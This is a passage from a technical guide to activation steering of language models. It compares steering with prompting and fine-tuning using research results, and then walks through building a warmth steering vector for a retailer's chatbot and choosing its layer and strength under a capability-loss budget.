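|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Written instruction | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trained low-rank change to activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Low-rank change to weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
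| ReFT-r1 | Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average difference between examples | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Feature with the matching label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
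| PCA | Main direction of variation among examples | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Probe | Direction of a trained classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| SSV | Vector trained on example answers | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, prompting performed best on average and fine-tuning second best, though full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is arguably a form of steering because it learns a change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model. Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model, which fits Braun and colleagues' finding that steering had its clearest advantage in small models.

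A direction can be good at recognising a concept but poor at producing it. In these results, difference in means was the best method for detecting concepts, scoring 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it steered much less effectively than prompting.

Better-trained steering has since outscored prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a separate strength for each token. Applied at every layer, it scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, but the smaller model's answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. Trained adapters that work from a written instruction come close to prompting.

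LoRA's score also depends on how it is trained. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a trained steering adapter on the smaller model, using its own version of the AxBench test. The AxBench finding that will last is probably that simple vectors and off-the-shelf SAE features work poorly for inserting arbitrary concepts, while the best trained methods score much closer to one another.

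### A second chance for SAE features

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE labels were part of the problem, since they often described individual tokens and missed more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much improving the labels would help. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, physics and sports, which users had tagged by topic. For each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then checked how well this share predicted each tag. A feature active on many of the tokens in baseball posts but rarely in other posts would be labelled "baseball".

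They discarded rare tags, along with features that showed little sign of affecting the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered by holding each feature at its own fixed value. With labels from several of the forums, SAE features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When they used 100 random features with their original labels, the results were about as poor as before. This suggests that much of the original failure came from how the features were chosen and labelled.

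The improvement is real, but LoRA's score of about 0.6 on this model was low and came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels, and it stayed ahead.

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained these chat models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what an SAE has found, but it matters much less to a company deploying a chat model, which benefits from that training at no extra cost. It matters more when the training is absent or weak, as in An and colleagues' base models, or when the company wants something that instructions don't control well. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production.

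### Where steering does better

Companies rarely need a chatbot to mention a particular thing, such as a bridge, in every answer. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering works better for broader targets by defining targets at three levels of detail. One target was to express autonomy, a narrower one was to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest was to use the word "self-authored". The table shows results for personality targets on Gemma 2 9B. The score is again a harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, but out of 4.

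| Method | Broad trait | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference in means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering matched prompting on the broad trait, but the simple vector almost never produced the exact wording. Stolfo and colleagues had the same trouble with answers that had to end in a specified sentence. Across personality, sentiment and language features, prompting averaged 3.10, the trained vector 2.56 and difference in means 1.98. Xu and colleagues think this sensitivity to detail helps explain prompting's lead in AxBench.

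Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, also found that steering beat prompting for some targets but not others. Their method filters out of the steering vector whatever the target shares with other concepts. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 82.4 out of 100 for personality traits and 89.4 for emotions, while prompting scored 70.4 and 76.7. On AxBench concepts, prompting scored higher, at 1.03 to steering's 0.84. They tuned the steering settings for each concept but used only a short instruction as the prompt, so a more carefully written prompt might narrow steering's lead on traits and emotions.

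They also tested whether the effect lasts. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B on five concepts, they measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept. With a system prompt, an instruction placed at the start of the chat, the share fell from 91% to 71%. With their own steering method, it fell from 93% to 80%. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. Steering can therefore fade less than an instruction over a long conversation, but only with a good enough vector.

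Steering is also a good option when the developer wants a particular amount of a behaviour. *DIAL* describes a test in which the prompt specified how strongly the model should follow an instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2, and this did not give fine control. With steering, the developer can vary the strength continuously. But an ordinary vector comes from texts that either show the behaviour or don't, so doubling the strength need not double the effect.

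### Steering as a form of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues argue that developers should treat steering as a standard way to adapt a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, whether or not it changes the weights. In their analogy, the weights form a landscape of possible behaviours. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path through it.

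They compare the methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute, data, usability, reversibility, and how well several adaptations combine. They judge steering to be specific, efficient and easy to reverse, but with weaker guarantees about the model's overall behaviour. They recommend fine-tuning for broad, permanent changes, prompting for quick, exploratory ones, and steering for temporary or context-dependent ones.

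This is a good reason to consider steering, but a weaker reason to choose it. Reversibility hardly sets steering apart, since a developer can also delete a prompt or remove a LoRA correction. The definition used by Ostermann and colleagues also requires reliability, which simple vectors often lack. They call the ratings indicative, and the ratings summarise earlier research without new experiments.

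Ostermann and colleagues warn that a vector for one concept can affect others that overlap with it in the activations, and that several vectors can interfere with each other. Researchers don't yet understand well how steering interacts with safety training. Developers have tools for LoRA but lack the equivalent for steering, such as libraries of tested vectors and reliable advice on which layer to use. Ostermann and colleagues therefore want steering to be one component of a larger system that also monitors and checks the model's behaviour.

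### Choosing a method

1. Start with a prompt and test it on realistic requests. If it falls short, add a few examples, which improved the results in Xu and colleagues' tests. If the instruction fades in a long chat, try repeating it with each message. A company with only a text interface has to stop here, unless the provider offers fine-tuning or steering as a service.

2. Try steering if the prompt produces the right behaviour in the wrong amount, or if the behaviour still fades over a long chat. It also suits products that need many variants of one model, because each variant can be a small vector or a few of them, and all the variants can share the same weights, as in FleetPilot.

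3. Keep the prompt when adding steering, at least at first. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, a trained steering method raised Gemma 2 9B's success rate from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1% with both. Phi-3 Mini went from 72.5% to 89.8%, with slightly less coherent answers.

4. Consider changing the output probabilities if the model follows instructions poorly and the target is mostly a matter of word choice. Guidance is an option when fine control is worth the cost of running the model twice.

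5. Fine-tune when the change should apply to nearly every request and last for the life of the product, and when there are enough good example answers to learn from. It is also the better choice for a skill or a body of stable knowledge that a prompt can't supply. Heyman and Vandeputte note that fine-tuning can accidentally override a model's safety training, so the developer should test refusals again afterwards.

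## Building a steering vector

Suppose a retailer wants its customer-service model to sound warmer without writing longer replies. The basic method is to subtract the average activation for neutral replies from the average for warm ones. The retailer must still choose which texts to compare, which tokens to take activations from, and how to turn the activations into one direction. Any of these choices can cause the vector to capture something other than warmth, most likely length in this case.

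### Writing the contrast pairs

Each contrast pair needs one customer question and two replies that differ only in warmth. For a late parcel, the neutral reply might be "Your parcel is running late. It will arrive on Thursday." The warm one might be "I'm sorry about the wait. It will arrive on Thursday." Both have ten words, two sentences and the same delivery date. Other pairs should use thanks, reassurance or interest in the customer's problem, because the vector would capture apologising if every warm reply opened with an apology.

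Warm replies usually run longer unless the writer sets a limit. In that case the difference in means is roughly

v ≈ w + cℓ

where w is the direction for warmth, ℓ is the direction for longer replies, and c is how much longer the warm replies are on average. More pairs won't help if the warm reply is nearly always the longer one, because averaging only cancels differences that go both ways. The retailer has to bring c to zero, either by matching lengths within each pair or by making the warm reply shorter as often as it is longer. The same applies to bullet points, exclamation marks and subject matter.

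Xenos and colleagues measured how much an unintended difference in topic can weaken a steering vector. For ten AxBench concepts, they built vectors from a natural mix of topics and from an equally large set with about 90% of the examples on one topic. The skewed set cut the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine similarity between the vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, so the vector mostly represented the topic. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues expect length and formatting to cause similar problems, but they tested only topic.

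Answer labels can contaminate a vector too. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model missed every contradiction, answering "entailment" instead. A vector built from its successes and failures raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%, but lowered accuracy on the entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%. Success and failure had corresponded almost perfectly to the two labels, so the vector had captured a preference for the word "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels on both sides of the contrast, swapping them in some examples, or removing the label directions from the vector.

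Balancing the letters may not cancel out their effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised whether A or B marked the target answer, but the model was still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied by dataset. The retailer wants free-form replies anyway, so it can avoid the problem by writing its pairs in that form.

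The best guide to how many pairs to use is *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), which compares vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. On most of 36 multiple-choice datasets, cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Ten pairs were usually enough when the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and Braun read the activations before any answer. Part of that stability may come from the repeated instruction, because every pair shares the same difference in wording. About 150 varied pairs seems a sensible start for the retailer.

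A few bad pairs do the most harm when they share the same fault. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that corrupted examples do more harm when they change the vector's direction than when they change its length. Adjusting the steering strength can correct the length but not the direction.

### Choosing which activations to read

Experiments published in July 2026 suggest that activations from just before the model shows a behaviour usually make a better steering vector than activations from text that already shows it, such as the retailer's finished warm replies. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the activations used to build the vector. They tested three models on 20 targets, including a happy tone, heavy use of emoji, mentions of coffee and refusal. They built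 each vector from 16 prompts and counted an answer to an unrelated everyday question as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

| Text the model read | Tokens used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% |
| Instruction and question | Average of all | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% |
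| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Answer only | Last | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Answer only | Average of all | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% |
| Instruction, examples and unfinished answer | Last | 38.9% | 64.0% | 62.5% |

The answer-only texts did worst on average, although they showed the target behaviour most clearly. The best source, in the last row, combined an instruction, three worked examples and a new question with the start of an answer. For the happy tone, one such start was "Overall, I want it to feel", which stops just before the emotion. The retailer's version could end with "I've checked your order, and I'm".

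These are the best results across many layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single fixed setting would achieve. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison, choosing the settings on one set of questions and scoring on another. The best source still beat the average over answer-only text by 25 to 41 percentage points.

In some tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big", the behaviour ends as soon as the answer appears. For these, activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations from text that included it. The model has to keep up a tone throughout the reply, however, so activations within the reply also carry a useful signal. For personas and styles on Gemma, a difference in means averaged over instruction, question and answer succeeded 96.9% of the time, against 93.4% for the last token of the instruction and question. With the answer alone,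 success fell to 67.0%. For warmth, it is therefore reasonable to use activations from the reply if the text also includes the instruction that led to it.

Activations from just before the behaviour also contain unrelated information about the question and the opening words. Ye and colleagues removed much of it by running the same question and opening again without the instruction or examples, then subtracting:

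v = (1/N) Σ (h_full − h_tail)

They call this tail subtraction. On Gemma it raised the average success rate to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for subtracting ordinary neutral prompts and 28.8% for subtracting nothing. The drawback for the retailer is that the examples appear on only one side of the subtraction, so if they are long, the vector also encodes length. Using neutral examples of equal length on the other side, with the same final question and opening, should fix this, but Ye and colleagues did not test that combination.

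The retailer must also decide whose writing to use. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared vectors built from correct and wrong answers. When the model's preference between the two kinds of answer was reversed, the vectors pointed in opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, although the labels stayed the same. A vector can therefore reflect how likely the model is to produce a text. If a copywriter wrote the warm replies and the model wrote the neutral ones, the vector might partly represent the difference between the two writers, so it is safer to have the same writer produce both.

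Bodin and colleagues went further with genesis steering, which takes both sets of contrasting examples from the model's own fine-tuning data. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token separately over 128 examples with refusals and 128 with compliant answers, then took the difference between the two averages. They did this for three safety datasets used to train Tülu 3 8B and four sources outside its training data. They scored each vector by the share of prompts it could switch between refusal and compliance at some steering strength, weighting both directions equally. Vectors from the training datasets scored about 0.96 on average, and those from the outside sources about 0.89.

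The advantage of these three datasets is better explained by their good contrasts between refusing and complying than by the model having trained on them. In the control experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven sources, the same three datasets averaged about 0.91 and the others about 0.82, a larger gap than on Tülu. On Tülu, examples left out of one training dataset also worked as well as those included, at 0.928 and 0.924.

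Many companies don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on. The guesses gave at most a small gain over random selection on Tülu and made the vectors worse on Llama. All of these tests concerned refusal. Training data rarely contain a warm and a neutral reply to the same question, so the retailer would probably have to write the missing reply.

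### Turning the activations into a direction

Once the retailer has activations for warm replies (h⁺) and neutral ones (h⁻), it needs to reduce them to one direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the most common method, the difference in means from the basic recipe. This method needs no training and weights every pair equally.

Principal component analysis looks for the direction of greatest variation. In the version that Ye and colleagues found strongest, d_i is the difference within pair i, d̄ is the average difference, and v is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

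Σ (u·(d_i − d̄))²

Because the formula subtracts the average, it finds the direction along which the pairs differ most from one another. That can be warmth if some replies are much warmer than others, but it may be length if the gaps in length vary more than the gaps in warmth. The formula also doesn't fix the direction's sign, so the retailer has to check which way along it is warmer.

A developer can instead train the vector by gradient descent. With the weights frozen, the computer repeatedly adjusts v to make the example replies more likely, which means minimising

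L(v) = −Σ log p(y_i | x_i, v)

Here x_i is a customer's question, y_i is the warm reply, and p is the probability that the model gives that reply when v is added to its activations. Other versions also use the neutral reply, and make the warm reply more likely relative to it. Training targets the output directly, but the vector will also make replies long if the warm examples are long. Results have ranged from close to zero in AxBench to better than the difference in means in Xu and colleagues' tests.

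The fourth option is a ready-made feature from a sparse autoencoder:

h′ = h + αm_f v_f

where v_f is the feature's direction and m_f sets its scale, for instance the highest value the feature reaches on sample text. The retailer might find a feature labelled "friendly language" and avoid writing contrast pairs altogether.

Ye and colleagues compared three of these methods on personas and styles in Gemma, using the last token of the instruction and question. Steering succeeded 96.3% of the time with principal components of the differences, 93.4% with the difference in means and 83.3% with SAE features. Averaging the positive examples without subtracting anything reached only 41.0%, so the subtraction mattered much more than the choice between the top two methods. In the personality tests by Xenos and colleagues, principal components of the target examples alone did better than the difference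 in means on two models and worse on the third. The difference in means is the sensible first choice because its results are close to those of principal components and it is the simplest method and the easiest to check.

### Do more interpretable features steer better?

An SAE feature with a readable label is easy to find but may not steer well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between interpretability and steering by training 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict from that description which new texts would activate it. They scored steering with the AxBench test, using 100 concepts per SAE.

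The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared in those with several hundred.

Wang and colleagues then chose features by their effect on the model's next word. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in

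C = −log p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a feature raises p_max from 0.5 to 0.8, C falls from 0.69 to 0.22. A large change in either direction suggests that the feature has real influence on the output. Choosing features this way roughly doubled the steering scores or better:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
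| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier selection method based on output | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study compared whole SAEs, so a link could still exist for individual features. Part of the gain may also come from trying several groups of features and keeping the best one for each SAE. Even so, the selected features scored below 0.4 out of 2. The retailer can use labels to shortlist features, but should test them before choosing.

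### Why steering can backfire on some inputs

A steering vector that makes replies warmer on average can still make some of them colder. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

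The slopes varied widely within every dataset, which the average does not show. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. Datasets that were easy to steer on one model also tended to be easy on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested which properties matter by writing the prompts in seven ways, with and without instructions, examples and a given answer. They used 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Ye and colleagues found that the source text mattered much more, perhaps because they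 scored free-form answers and also tested activations averaged over whole texts.

Braun and colleagues found two properties that predicted success. The first is agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(d_i, v)

If the pairs disagree about the direction, their average represents few of them well. The second is separation. Projecting every activation onto v gives one number per text, and the separation index compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

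d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the group averages and s₊² and s₋² are the variances.

In the earlier worked example with three pairs of formal and casual texts, the vector was (2, 0, −1). The cosines for the three differences are 0.91, 0.94 and 0.95, so agreement is about 0.94. The projections are 6, 7 and 2 for the formal texts (mean 5, variance 7) and 1, 0 and −1 for the casual ones (mean 0, variance 1), so d′ = 5/2 = 2.5. In Braun and colleagues' results, datasets with higher values on both measures had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

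A later study extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that the best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance within the two groups:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

For the formal and casual texts, the ratio is 5/(3 + 2) = 1. Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio correlated with the steering slope at 0.76, and agreement did almost as well. In simulated data with a known target direction, the difference in means had usually found that direction when the ratio was high. However, the correlations come from multiple-choice tests, and neither study established that the measures predict how well steering produces warmth in free-form text.

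### Checks to run before steering

High agreement and clear separation don't prove that the vector represents warmth. If every warm reply is also longer, the difference in length will improve both measures. The retailer should therefore first check whether the replies differ in ways other than warmth.

1. Compare the warm and neutral replies on word count, number of sentences, formatting and topic. Rewrite pairs until the averages match.

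2. Build a second vector from long and short neutral replies, and measure its cosine similarity with the warmth vector. If the two overlap noticeably, rewrite the pairs or remove the overlap with v′ = v − (v·u)u, where u is the length vector scaled to length 1. This is how Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction. It may also remove some warmth if the model represents the two together.

3. Build the vector again from a random 100 pairs and compare it with the vector from all of them. If the similarity is well below 0.9, add more pairs. In Braun's thesis, the datasets that were easier to steer also gave stable vectors from fewer pairs.

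4. Calculate the agreement and read the pairs with the lowest cosines. Some may contain mistakes. Others may show a different kind of warmth, such as humour instead of reassurance, which may need its own vector.

5. Calculate d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio on pairs that played no part in building the vector. A vector tends to separate its own examples better than new ones.

The research sets no passing threshold for these measures, so they are most useful for comparing candidates, such as two sets of pairs or two layers. They can also miss a reversed effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) that separate the two groups well but reduce the target behaviour when added. Before tuning the strength, the retailer should generate a few replies with the vector added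 and a few with it subtracted, and confirm that the replies with it added are warmer.

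## Setting the steering strength

The retailer must now decide how much of the warmth vector to add, which is the hardest setting to get right. Customers won't notice a difference if it adds too little, but too much makes the replies repetitive and then meaningless. The usable range depends on the model, the layer and the behaviour, so the retailer can't copy a number from someone else's project. In one search for the best strength, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* tried values from 0.2 to 8 for Qwen models and from 0.05 to 2 for Llama models, whose activations differ in size from Qwen's.

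### How a model responds to stronger steering

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what should happen as the strength rises. They used a simplified language model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept, and a steering vector made by difference in means. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after texts without it. In this simplified model, steering at strength α changes the token's probability p(z) to

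p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × e^(αM(z))

Suppose the retailer's model is about to fill the gap in "We'd be … to help", and the only candidates are "delighted" (M = 2), "happy" (M = 1) and "able" (M = −1). With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| α | "delighted" | "happy" | "able" | Either warm word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
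| 3 | 69% | 31% | under 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% | over 99% |

As steering strength increases, the chance of a warm word follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. "Happy" becomes more likely up to a point, then loses ground to "delighted", which has the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall like this, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it. At moderate strengths, the model therefore favours warm words but still has several to choose from. At higher strengths, it uses "delighted" in every reply. At very low strengths, warm words may become more likely but still be too rare to appear in the replies.

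The damage grows slowly at first. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and for small α it rises by about

½Vα²

where V is the variance of M(z) among the model's likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. At very large strengths, the vector swamps everything else in the residual stream. A transformer rescales the stream before it computes the next-token probabilities, so these end up depending on the vector alone and the prompt no longer matters.

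Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, sycophancy and mathematics. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as expected, and cross-entropy rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. The share of answers that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation became the most likely next token. They acknowledge that real texts mix several concepts, so the theory is a better guide to the shape of the curves than to the right value of α. The theory also implies that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, so any fixed value is a compromise.

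Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured similar curves on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took pairs of answers with opposite attitudes, such as a good and a bad restaurant review, and tracked the log-odds of the target answer against its opposite. The log-odds rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then flattened. The model's probability of giving either sensible answer was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

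Their explanation is that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that training has prepared the later layers to handle. They model the log-odds as

(aα + b) × D(α) + c

where D is close to 1 for weak steering and shrinks as the activations leave that region. The fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. However, D has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero, so the close fit is better evidence for the shape of the response than for the explanation. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, which compared broad and narrow targets, Xu and colleagues also found that the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency peaked at moderate strengths. Adjusting the strength helped most with broad traits, which is encouraging for a target like warmth.

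### Relative strength

The same α can be a nudge in one model and a shove in another. A more comparable measure is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation it is added to:

η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at the same layer. In an invented example, the retailer tries its warmth vectors at two layers of one model and one layer of another:

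| Where the retailer steers | Vector length | Typical activation length | η at α = 1 | α needed for η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, layer 14 | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Model A, layer 24 | 8 | 160 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Model B, layer 14 | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

If the retailer tuned α to 2 at layer 14 of model A and then switched to model B without changing α, the relative strength would triple from 0.2 to 0.6.

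Ignoring this difference can also distort research results. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. At a fixed α, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the length of the unscaled vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times that of the activations, with no clear relation to model size, so the same α steered some models more strongly than others relative to their activations. When Wu, Zhao and Chen used relative strength and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with size, though their data could not rule out a moderate one.

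The retailer still has to choose a value for the relative strength. In the same experiments, the effect peaked at low or intermediate relative strengths and declined at higher ones. With one hand-picked layer and strength for all five models, the share of concepts that passed the steering test varied erratically, from 25% to 88%. With settings chosen on held-out concepts, it ranged from 71% to 100%.

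### Choosing a strength within a limit on damage

Raj tested a procedure that sets an explicit limit on how much ability the model may lose. The experiments covered four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AI systems. Each question had two possible answers, and the behaviour score was the probability of the target answer when the model chose between them. The procedure has five steps:

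1. Split the examples of each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test.

2. Choose the layer on behaviour alone. Raj tried every layer at α = −1 and α = 1 and found the one with the largest difference in score. Raj then tried nine layers centred on that one, each at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

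3. Measure the capability loss at that layer. Raj ran the model at each strength on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). For each benchmark, Raj calculated the change in accuracy and took the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, a cautious estimate of the loss.

4. Set a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength is allowed only if the cautious estimate stays within the budget on all three benchmarks. Of the allowed strengths, take the one with the largest behavioural gain, or leave the model unsteered if none of them helps.

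5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new questions. A setting survives if the behavioural gain is clearly above zero and all three benchmarks are still within the budget. There is no second attempt at tuning, because that would turn the test questions into tuning data.

Here is how step 4 might look for the retailer, again with invented numbers, all in percentage points:

| α | Gain in warmth | Worst cautious estimate on the benchmarks |
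|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 9 | −2.2 |
| 1.5 | 12 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 11 | −7.5 |

A budget of 1 point allows only α = 0.5, while 3 points allow α = 1 and 5 points allow α = 1.5. The retailer has no reason to use α = 2, which does more damage than α = 1.5 and adds less warmth. Raj calls the best gain available at each budget the behaviour–capability frontier.

In Raj's results, the behavioural gains carried over to new questions very well. Across 109 distinct settings, the rank correlation between the gain on the tuning questions and the gain on the test questions was 0.945. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the first and 12.4 on the second. Staying within the capability budget was harder. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases at each budget:

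| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Survived the final test | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude cases where the procedure selected no steering. Of all 56 cases, 16% produced a setting that survived with a budget of 1 point, compared with 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5. A budget of 3 points therefore looks like a sensible place to start, because raising it to 5 adds few surviving settings.

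The strict budget probably makes steering look more harmful than it is, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, correcting half of them and making the other half wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change still extends to about 1 point below zero, so the setting could fail. A company that can tolerate only a very small loss needs more test questions.

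Raj also checked whether adding any vector of the same size would have worked. One control used random vectors as long as the real one, and another used the same contrast pairs with the labels randomly swapped. In the strictest control, Raj scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. Each control produced an average gain close to zero, so the vector's direction matters, and the gain isn't just a result of disrupting the model.

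### Which layers to try

The best layers fell in a narrow band within each model, but the band differed between models. Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 16 of 32 in the two Llama models and Mistral, and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that steering towards concepts such as Paris worked best even later, about 80% of the way through the model. They measured the effect on the probabilities of particular words, which may favour layers close to the output.

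*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) may help narrow the search. It found that steering was stronger for concepts that the model's final output step could already decode from an intermediate layer's activations. Difference in means failed when a concept was present in a more complicated form. But the test used concepts with a single correct next token, which warmth does not have.

A smaller search may be enough for a first version. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one that starts with two candidate layers and whole-number strengths from 1 to 5. The model answers five questions for each combination. Among the combinations with an average coherence of at least 75, the search keeps the one that shows the trait most strongly, then tries strengths within 0.5 of that combination's strength in steps of 0.1. The search scores written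 answers directly, which suits the retailer better than multiple-choice questions. But five questions are very few, so the retailer should confirm the chosen setting on a larger set of new questions.

### What the budget does not protect

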